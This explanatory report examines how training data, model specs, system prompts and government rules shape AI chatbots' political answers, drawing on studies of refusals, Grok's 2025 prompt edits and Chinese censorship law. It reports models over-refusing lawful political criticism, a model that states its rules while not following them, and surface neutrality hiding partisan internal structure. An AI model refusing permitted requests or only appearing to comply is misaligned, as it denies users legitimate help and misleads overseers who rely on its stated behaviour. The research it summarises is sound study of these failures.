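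The models learned the stances in their samples. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca answers were supportive. Developers normally use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political opinions. Bhatia and colleagues think the WildChat answers were mostly neutral because they came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If they are right, OpenAI's early guidance to reviewers may have influenced models that other organizations built.

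Preference optimization on two popular datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call this effect minimal, which fits their results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13. But on climate change, one algorithm raised support by 0.27, a bigger change than Alpaca had caused on immigration.

They suspected that the datasets were the reason, because the better and worse answers in a pair usually differed in length or tone and took similar stances. They therefore had another model write two new answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The outcome on immigration depended heavily on the algorithm:

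- **PPO** hardly moved the smaller Llama model in either direction. It penalizes a model for departing from its fine-tuned version, and a weaker penalty allowed more drift.
- **DPO** raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53 when the training favored support. When the training favored opposition, the model moved only partway, and opposition did not become its main stance.
- **SimPO** raised support by 0.15. It stops pushing once the model prefers the chosen answer by a set margin.

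These results bear on the new instruction in Apple's leaked rater guidelines to treat diversity programs as sensitive. The instruction can change a model's stance only if raters see pairs of answers that handle the subject differently and the training algorithm allows the stance to shift. If most pairs differ in style, the instruction may affect very few grades.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found a weaker connection between political training data and political answers. Fine-tuning changed models' scores on the test, but the political content of the data made no distinct difference. This may be compatible with the finding by Bhatia and colleagues, since they let the models answer freely and the test forces a choice. But if any fine-tuning can change a score, a new model may score differently on the Political Compass even though its developer changed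 nothing about politics.

### A model that knows the rules but doesn't follow them

Neither of those studies trained a model on a set of written rules. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, where they trained models on many documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. A dispatcher could follow the charter or choose the most profitable option.

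They then gave one model 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that put profit ahead of the charter, that figure fell to 13 percent. Yet the model retained its knowledge of the clauses and stated a preference for following rules over making money about as often as before.

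Something similar could happen with political rules. Suppose a company adds a passage on even-handedness to its spec, but its fine-tuning data still includes a few hundred old answers that lecture conservative users. The new model might explain the passage accurately but still lecture these users. Anyone who tested it only by asking about its principles would wrongly conclude that the change had worked.

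Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the model had read about but not practiced. The charter had seven clauses, and the later training examples demonstrated only five. Compliance with the other two was 19 percent in a model that had never read the charter and 53 percent in one that had. For a smaller model, the figures were 26 and 37 percent. The gains shrank when the researchers also replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two clauses with descriptions of the same length. The worked examples in OpenAI's Model Spec, such as the one about Independence Day, therefore deserve attention, because they may influence a model more than the general principle they illustrate.

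The researchers acknowledge that leading AI companies may use better methods, and choosing ships is very different from discussing abortion. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

A model can also follow a neutrality rule only on the surface. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a model gave balanced answers to all 84 political prompts after its alignment training, but a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, still detected partisan structure. It is unclear whether a new prompt or a little more training could bring partisan content back into the answers.

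### How often OpenAI's models follow the Spec

OpenAI published Model Spec Evals, its own test of compliance with its Model Spec, on 25 March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains that the test has 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Spec. Each prompt comes with a short note describing a compliant answer. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times from 1 to 7, and OpenAI counts the answer as compliant only if the median is 6 or 7.

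| Model | Compliance with the whole Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer, including its own, and ranked first. The ranking may be accurate, but a model is likely to interpret an ambiguous rule the same way when grading as when answering. Guo and Wolfe had people check the grading notes against sample answers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

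The test is much less informative about political objectivity, because OpenAI compares its models by chapter and the chapter on seeking the truth also covers honesty and flattery. In almost every chapter, GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and GPT-4o lowest, at least 10 percentage points apart. The instructions for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* software include a sample run in which GPT-4o mini complied with 67 percent of the truth-seeking prompts and 62 percent of all prompts. That run used one answer per prompt, graded once, while the published results used 20 answers. The test has fewer than three prompts for the average point in the Spec, so even a careful run could reveal little about compliance with one sentence on political balance.

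In its October 2025 test of political bias, OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). A user who asks an angry question about immigration is thus less likely to get the answer the Spec describes than one who asks a neutral question.

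Another problem with comparing generations is that OpenAI judged older models by newer rules. A model that had learned the 2024 rule against trying to change anyone's mind would lose marks for obeying it, even though that rule was in force when OpenAI trained the model.

OpenAI calls the effect small but gives no estimate. The results offer some support, since GPT-5 Thinking scored highest even though it came out before the last three revisions then in force. But those revisions were mostly about agents, mental health and teenagers, and the test leaves out agents. The February 2025 rewrite is more likely to have lowered GPT-4o's score. OpenAI could measure the effect by grading the same answers against the rules from before and after that rewrite. For example, if GPT-4o complied with 78 percent of the old rules and 72 percent of the new ones, six points of its gap with later models would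 come from the change in rules.

Few other companies provide even this much. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers who publish a spec should also report how closely their models follow it and how they check.

### Partisan instructions in the system prompt

Researchers can test a system prompt far more easily than a spec, because they don't have to train anything. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, told models to act as political consultants with either a "left" or a "right" position, then asked them 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop subsidizing art. The difference between the two sets of answers shows how far the instruction moved the model.

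Most models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and a small Gemma model shifted clearly on both kinds of freedom. The researchers then added specific positions on nine subjects, such as vaccine mandates and immigration, to the prompt, but this made little difference.

Political cues in the user's message worked better. When Bianchi and colleagues included four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in that message, the larger and newer models adapted more reliably, especially on economics. A few partisan remarks from a user may therefore influence a model more than a company's neutral system prompt.

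The study may understate what a system prompt can do. Many of the models were small, and the researchers allowed only "yes" or "no" answers, so a model couldn't change its emphasis or its choice of sources. The results were also sensitive to wording, as most models shifted in unexpected ways when the researchers reversed the questions so that "yes" meant less freedom. The experiment tested how well models obey partisan instructions, but no prompt asked for neutrality, so it doesn't show how well they obey a request for balance.

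### Grok's prompt edits in 2025

xAI's Grok provides a test with a large commercial model. People at the company repeatedly edited its instructions during 2025, and the effects were sometimes obvious within hours. Most of the July entries below follow The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

| Date | Change to the instructions | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
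| February | Ignore sources that say Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Grok left those sources out when users asked who spread the most misinformation |
| 14 May | A passage about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations |
| 6 July | Permission to be "politically incorrect" | Grok associated the left with more political violence |
| 8 July | xAI withdrew that permission after Grok praised Hitler | A brief exception to the move right |
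| 11 July | Don't "blindly trust" mainstream media | Most test answers were further right than in May |
| 15 July | The permission returned | No separate result reported |

xAI blamed individuals for the first two edits. Its co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the February instruction without approval, and the company removed it after users discovered it. xAI also called the May edit unauthorized. It promised stricter review and began publishing Grok's prompts, which gave outsiders a record of later changes.

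The New York Times used past versions of Grok's prompt to run something close to a controlled experiment. It asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under prompts from different dates. Grok wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

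Musk had complained in June about a Grok answer on the same subject that described right-wing violence as deadlier. He accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his favorite causes, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Users also noticed changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" after xAI told it to assume that some media viewpoints were biased.

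The edits had large but imprecise effects. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes findings that, by 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. That is at least 21 of the 41 answers moving right and about 14 moving left, so the net shift was much smaller than the headlines implied.

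A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which is strong evidence that the prompt caused most of the slant. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports one exception to the rightward trend, immediately after Grok's antisemitic posts in early July. xAI had just withdrawn the "politically incorrect" line, which would explain the exception if the line had been pushing the answers to the right.

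The antisemitic posts are harder to attribute to that line. In a statement reposted on *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, which was active for 16 hours and left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users of X. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying model. The update had reactivated old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. If xAI's account is right, text still caused the failure, but anyone who read only the published prompt would have attributed it to the wrong sentence.

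When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's first, a political influence that did not come from any written instruction. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it looked for the company's or Musk's view. Nobody could have predicted this behavior by reading the prompt, but xAI could correct it there, and added a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis".

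None of these edits appears to have been a response to the government, and all of them came before the executive order on ideological neutrality. Grok is still useful evidence of how much anyone who wants a political result can change a model's answers by editing its prompt.

### The America.gov chatbot

The US government launched a chatbot at America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal services. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. On its first day, it contradicted the president. Asked about 2020, it answered that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome" (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). It also attributed recent warming largely to human emissions and said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

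The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The chatbot now declined to answer "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

The refusals weren't consistent. At about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz asked the chatbot who won in 2020 and got a refusal, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232 (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). Another colleague got different responses by rewording the question. By the time Axios published the story that afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again.

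Nobody outside the project knows the cause. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated" to give accurate information, and the General Services Administration did not immediately respond to questions about the chatbot's guardrails. Lotz and the experts she interviewed raised several possibilities:

- **An edited system prompt.** This fits the timing best. The refusals began during the launch, covered several embarrassing subjects at once and gave similar reasons.
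- **Chance.** A question about a disputed election may be so close to the model's idea of "too political" that it answers one time and refuses the next.
- **Two models.** Gemini and Grok may apply the same instruction differently.
- **Stored answers.** The site may reuse an answer for up to two hours. This could have blurred the moment of a change, but answers left over from Tuesday afternoon would have expired well before Wednesday morning.

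The first three could all be true. If someone had added a vague instruction to avoid political commentary, two models could easily have applied it inconsistently, which would explain the sudden refusals and the mixture of answers the next day. The original answers could have returned later because of a second edit or by chance.

Fortune's editors ran Weissert's article under a headline saying the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the article gives no evidence of who was responsible. An official might also have had an ordinary reason to keep a service for benefits and forms out of political arguments. The chatbot was still contradicting Trump on other subjects on 30 September, when it rejected his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). A thorough effort to protect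 him from contradiction would have covered inflation too.

Asking the same question 50 times an hour from one place could have narrowed down the cause. A jump in refusals from 2 percent to 60 percent would have pointed to a change in the system, while a steady rate near 30 percent would have pointed to chance. The reporters asked only a few times each, and those who got a plain answer on the first day had little reason to keep asking.

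The government operates America.gov, unlike Google's and xAI's own chatbots, so officials can change its political answers without asking either company to revise a published rule.

### How quickly and reliably each route works

A model spec does not affect a finished model unless the company uses it to write sample answers, guide raters or draft a system prompt. Each of these methods works differently.

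| Route | When answers change | How reliably they match the text | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | In the next conversation | Strong effects on Grok, with side effects; weak in many models that Bianchi and colleagues tested | Restore the old prompt |
| Sample answers | After training and release | Models pick up stances quickly, including ones nobody intended | Train again |
| Rater guidelines | After new grades and more training | Depends on how much the graded answers differ and on the algorithm | Collect new grades and train again |
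| Model spec | Whenever the company applies it by one of the other routes | 72 to 89 percent overall on OpenAI's own test | Changing the text back isn't enough |

OpenAI gives several reasons besides delay why its models don't fully match the Spec. Training can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, it can't cover every situation, and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. The shipping experiments reproduced all three problems on a small scale. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering is a real-world example of training that accidentally taught the wrong behavior. Ahmed and colleagues recount that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

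A prompt affects only the product that uses it, so businesses could get a more neutral Grok than users of X did. Training affects every product built on the model, including outside developers' products that don't use the company's prompt.

These differences help identify why answers changed. Editing a prompt should shift answers suddenly, and reversing the edit should restore them just as suddenly. A change in training should appear when a new model comes out and then persist. The pattern is only a clue, because a company can replace the model behind a product without announcing it, as Mistral apparently did midway through Vasilyev's study.

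The delay in training can also make a rule change look like a response to the wrong political event. If the first model to follow OpenAI's October 2026 rule on taking sides comes out in February 2027, users will notice the change a few weeks after Democrats take control of Congress, although OpenAI wrote the rule before the midterms.

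## Comparisons between countries

Governments differ far more between countries than from one US administration to the next, so their influence on AI models should be easier to detect across borders. Chinese law restricts what chatbots may write about politics, and the differences between Chinese models and others are large and closely match those restrictions. American models also treat some foreign rulers more gently than others, but the reasons are much less clear.

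### Which rulers a model will criticize

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared how models respond to requests for criticism of ten governments. The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions. Meta pays into the trust that funds the Board but had no role in the study, which included a Meta model.

In March 2026 the Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for criticism (a protest flyer or a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for material that justified or satirized violence. Each request named one of four targets in a given place, such as its leader or its government, and the Board sent it five times. Excluding technical failures, the Board received 13,524 responses. It sent all the requests in English from an Australian internet address.

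Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The models refused 34 percent of requests to criticize the first group and 14 percent for the second. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) gives the figure for China as 45 percent. Allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the first group. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the odds were clearly higher for the first group, but how much higher is uncertain.

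The gap was specific to criticism. Models refused to give an opinion 41 percent of the time for both groups, and they refused nearly all the requests about violence. It also varied a lot between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for criticism at all, and GPT-5.2 refused about as often for one group as for the other (24 and 23 percent). But Gemini 3 Pro's refusals rose from 1 percent for the permissive group to 30 percent for the restrictive one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 16 to 59 percent. (The Board calls this model Claude Sonnet 4, but the version it lists is 4.5.)

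*Meta Oversight Board study* (Tang, 2026), a news report, opens with the finding that Claude would make a pamphlet critical of Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one critical of the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia and China. The table shows how many flyers three of the models wrote in five attempts.

| Target of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
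| Donald Trump, US | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Charles III, UK | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Local law only roughly predicts these results. Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer about Erdoğan, although Turkey is in the restrictive group. Claude usually refused to criticize Taiwan's president, whom people in Taiwan can criticize freely.

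### Why American models protect foreign rulers

Anthropic's published rules do not explain Claude's refusals well. Anthropic had allowed campaign leaflets since September 2025, before it released Sonnet 4.5. Claude sometimes said it couldn't make protest flyers about any political leader, but it made all five of the Trump flyers. The Oversight Board found no sign of a rule against such flyers, and it warned that a model's account of its own refusals is unreliable. Anthropic's consumer system prompt can't have caused the refusals either, because the Board replaced it with a short instruction to be helpful and do as the user asked. Unpublished rater guidelines could still have contributed.

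Legal caution is another possible explanation. The companies tell their customers to obey local laws, and Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when it refused. But an Australian who prints a flyer about that king is acting legally in Australia. A company-wide legal policy would also have affected Google's other model, Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing.

Training data may explain more of the difference between countries' models. Tang also describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, which found that material influenced by governments can affect American models, especially in languages other than English. ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

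State media can make up a substantial part of a model's training data in a less common language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media account for 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. A new government that took over a state broadcaster could therefore influence later models without contacting an AI company.

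State propaganda is a less convincing explanation for the flyer results, because the Board wrote in English, and there is plenty of criticism of Xi in English. The models didn't seem to admire the restrictive governments either, since when they answered, they were less likely to recommend supporting them than the permissive ones. But they were more likely to advise against protesting restrictive governments, and 57 percent of the answers that did so mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. Such warnings would make sense for someone in Riyadh, but the user was in Australia. The models may have learned to associate countries with restrictive governments with danger and then applied ordinary safety training too broadly.

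Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the study, similarly writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. The Associated Press asked several AI companies for a response, but Tang's story doesn't include one. Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't replied to the AP's questions about the *Nature* study either.

A newer Claude model did not show the same caution about China in a different test. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of requests involving well-founded criticism of China and 70 percent of those involving harmless political claims. The two tests differ too much for their results to prove that Anthropic fixed the problem. If it did, it did so without revising its public usage policy.

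### What Chinese law requires

China's government regulates the political content of AI models directly. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the main text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023:

- **Content.** Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.
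- **Approval.** Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Their providers must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the registration.
- **Penalties.** Article 21 refers violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, privacy and technology.

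Companies must also use lawful training data, and screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. The regulator has sent specialized teams to audit models, focusing strongly on whether they give "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters.

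Unlike the US government's purchasing rules on neutrality, China's rules apply to services for the public, and a company that ignores them can't legally release its product.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 3 percent. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology.

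Chinese training data could explain some of this gap, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet. If it explained the whole gap, asking in English should have removed most of it. Refusals fell in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap also shrank on less sensitive questions about China, which suggests that general technical weaknesses weren't the main cause.

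ChatGLM allows a rough comparison of Chinese models from before and after the Measures took effect. Its developers released the tested version before then, and it refused far less than later Chinese models. But ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less, and one early model is not enough to establish a trend.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed a more precise test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and varied only the city names and the word for the government, so the same petition might be set in Beijing, Washington or an invented town. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused these requests in English.

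| Setting | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China.

Chinese models also refused requests to mobilize others more often (60 percent) than requests that only expressed an opinion (33 percent). They refused more than half of the requests to mobilize people in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors concentrated on posts that could bring people together and left much criticism alone. The models were less selective, refusing 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. Three of the four models weren't just confusing such criticism with mobilization, since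 they could nearly always tell the two apart when Liu and colleagues asked them to. Their developers may have preferred to restrict too much because the penalty for restricting too little is greater.

Counting refusals can understate the restrictions. In Chinese, 23 percent of the models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright but often left out sensitive material or replaced it with wording closer to the government's position. Pan and Xu used different questions, which may explain why they measured a higher refusal rate of 36 percent.

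Developers apply Chinese content rules both in training and through filters on their online services, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Restrictions from training remain when someone else downloads the model, and DeepSeek R1's have passed to smaller models trained on its answers. A foreign business could therefore apply these rules to its own customers without knowing it.

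Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals. The case is still strong, because the law requires this behavior, the regulator checks for it, and the Chinese models are most restrictive about China. But American models also refused more when a request was set in China. Their refusal rate rose by 23 percentage points, compared with 62 for the Chinese models. Chinese law probably did not cause the American increase, so whatever did may also explain part of the Chinese one.

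### When a model's origin matters less

A Chinese model can be heavily restricted on Chinese politics and still resemble American models on German taxes. Exler and colleagues tested models with the German voting quiz and found no significant effect of country of origin. The American model they tested, Simplescaling S1, was only 1.8 percentage points further from the center than the Chinese DeepSeek R1.

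This result comes from only one pair of models, and the researchers recommend a larger sample. S1 also represents American AI poorly, because its developers fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two models with partly Chinese origins might well give similar answers.

Research on political figures has found larger differences. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 people and rated how favorable each description was. The ratings differed between models from Arabic-speaking countries, China, Russia and the West, and between languages. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models' refusals and omissions about political figures mostly suited the provider's home audience.

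These results are compatible with the German one if a government's influence is strongest on subjects it cares about. The Chinese government has little reason to care whether a chatbot supports a German speed limit, but it cares a great deal about how a chatbot describes Xi Jinping. A test of general left-right lean could therefore miss government influence completely.

### The 2026 election in Sweden

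In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before the Swedish election of 13 September 2026. They gave the models writing tasks in Swedish, such as essays and speeches, on 107 policy proposals, many more than the number of questions in the German quiz. They collected about 148,000 responses between 30 July and 12 August. Another model then rated each text on a five-point scale from +2 (entirely in favor of the proposal) to −2 (entirely against it).

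For example, Grok produced 74 usable texts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender when the prompt didn't ask for a particular side. Eleven were entirely in favor, 1 mostly in favor, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its position was therefore:

(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also showed more support than the others for banning burqas in public and for requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants.

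DeepSeek's positions were close to those of Claude, Gemini and France's Mistral, which supports the German finding with a much longer list of issues. ChatGPT differed mainly because it gave balanced answers more often. Grok, an American model, ranked the proposals most differently, so on these issues the company mattered more than the country. Vasilyev's results support this, since Mistral's chatbot ranked the last four US administrations in the same order as its American rivals did.

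Bruinsma and colleagues also measured the average distance between each model and Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, then in opposition, although Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, who led the government. The differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model.

The measure also favors moderate parties. Each party's position on an issue was scored −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that was neutral on every issue would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest positions, regardless of that party's politics. This may partly explain the Social Democrats' apparent advantage, especially for ChatGPT, which was usually neutral and almost exactly as close to the Center Party.

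The study found little sign that companies had adjusted their models to suit the Swedish government. But the researchers measured the answers only once, before the vote, so their results can't show whether the election changed anything. They recorded the model versions and dates, which would help anyone who repeats the test.

### One transition in one country

Three other democracies changed governments around the time of the US transition. In Britain, Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. In Germany, the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz succeeded a Social Democratic chancellor in May 2025. A month later, South Korea's presidency passed from the conservatives to Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party. None of the rule changes described so far has a stated connection to these events.

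Comparing companies' rules before and after these handovers would be especially useful because different sides won. If companies generally adjust to the winner, any changes aimed at Britain and South Korea should suit the left, and any aimed at Germany should suit the right. Without such a comparison, the case that changes of government affect the rules rests largely on one transition in one country. China's rules show that a state can influence models by law, but they don't show that companies respond to elections, because the government that issued them was already in power.

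With only one change of government to study, it is hard to separate its effects from those of other events at about the same time. DeepSeek released R1 in the month Trump took office, which increased competition, and OpenAI was already working to reduce refusals. Studying more companies helps only a little, because they all experienced the same events. If OpenAI, Meta and Apple moved in the same direction in early 2025, they may have been responding to the new president, to each other or to the same customers.

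It is also impossible to tell whether companies respond to new governments in general or were responding to Trump in particular, who took an unusual interest in the politics of chatbots. Companies that adapted to him might not change their rules under a president who never mentioned the subject.

Even clear evidence that OpenAI changed nothing after the British election would prove little about its independence. OpenAI writes one Model Spec for users everywhere, and the British government has much less power over an American company than the US government does. Developers based in the country holding the election would be a better test. The next good opportunity is April 2027, when France, where Mistral is based, elects a president.

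## What an auditable change log would show

Several AI companies publish a record of changes to their written rules, and outside groups archive many of the texts. These records usually show when the public wording changed, but they seldom show who wanted the change or whether it affected the model's answers. A fuller log could supply much of this missing information before the next two transfers of power in Washington, in January 2027 and January 2029.

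### What the companies record

OpenAI's repository of Model Spec versions is the most detailed public history of a model spec. By October 2025 OpenAI had made only three commits (saved sets of edits) there, about one per release, so the repository contains the finished texts but not the drafts or the arguments over them.

OpenAI's release notes omit the Spec revisions of February and April 2025. OpenAI announced the February rewrite in a blog post, where it also told readers not to expect a post about every later update. A researcher who relied on the release notes would miss a revision that greatly changed the political passages.

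OpenAI reveals less about changes to its models. On 5 November 2024, the day of the presidential election, it updated GPT-4o mini and published a one-sentence note that didn't describe the change. The timing is almost certainly a coincidence, but outsiders can't check that from the note. Three months earlier, OpenAI had said it would like to tell users exactly how a new version of GPT-4o answered differently, but was still researching how to measure and explain this. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers still includes such entries, such as one on 24 November 2026 that recorded a new version of the model behind ChatGPT without explaining what was new.

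OpenAI also announces some edits to its system prompts without publishing the wording. In January 2026, for example, it changed a prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Other changes are accidental, so a log of deliberate changes would omit them. That same month, OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 could reason in its "Extended" mode, and it didn't restore the setting until 4 February.

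Anthropic doesn't give reasons for the edits to its published system prompts, and even a complete set of prompts wouldn't show every change to the service. Vasilyev found that on six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days, its comments were about 16 percent longer and it gave twice as many presidential actions a score of zero. For one day in the middle of this period, it gave the January date again and its comments returned to their normal length. Anthropic may have been running a different model or configuration under the same name.

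xAI's published prompts for Grok have a similar gap, since they didn't show the reactivated instructions that the company blamed for the antisemitic posts of July 2025.

None of the three companies publishes a full history of its rater guidelines, its training data or the terms on model behavior in its government contracts.

### Outside archives

An outside archive can reveal edits that a company makes to a page without announcing them. As People of Color in Tech reported, The Midas Project noticed in March 2025 that Anthropic had deleted its Biden-era commitments. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's Watchtower dashboard, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Rules on political answers mostly fall outside safety policies.

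Open Terms Archive, a project that records the terms of online services, has broader coverage. Its first AI collection followed 48 services from September 2023 to December 2025 and checked their pages twice a day, so it spans the whole US transition. According to the project, a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris started the collection to study how AI services respond to changing regulation, and volunteers later took it over. A newer collection has followed 12 services since 11 November 2025. The two overlap by three weeks, so a researcher can check that they agree before combining them.

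Neither collection lists the United States as a jurisdiction. The first covers the European Union and China, and the second covers only the EU. Many AI companies use the same policy worldwide, but if a company wrote separate terms for Americans after an election, these collections could miss them.

ConductAtlas, a subscription service, saves 789 documents from 343 platforms every day. It stores the original page with the time of capture and, where possible, a link to an independent copy in the Wayback Machine, according to its page *How the archive is captured and verified*. Its *Governance comparison* lists Anthropic's latest usage policy under 9 October 2026, one day after Anthropic announced it, and rates the revision's severity as medium. ConductAtlas grades changes by their effect on users' rights and obligations, so the rating doesn't measure political importance. It also uses Claude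 for the analysis, which means an Anthropic model helped grade Anthropic's own policy.

Some companies outside AI change their rules without warning. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) examined 14 changes at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, and seven came with no advance notice. The researchers chose the examples to show different kinds of disclosure, so the sample doesn't show how common such changes are. One of the seven was LinkedIn's ban on political ads, which it added to its community guidelines in October 2025 and announced nowhere else.

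Some records of a policy change give only its date. Syntax's *Third-Party Policies (with Last Updated Dates)*, a technology firm's list of its suppliers' terms, gives the effective date of OpenAI's usage policies as 29 January 2025, nine days after the inauguration. The list doesn't include the text of the policies, so it can't show whether OpenAI changed a political rule or fixed a broken link. Copies from before and after that date would show what changed.

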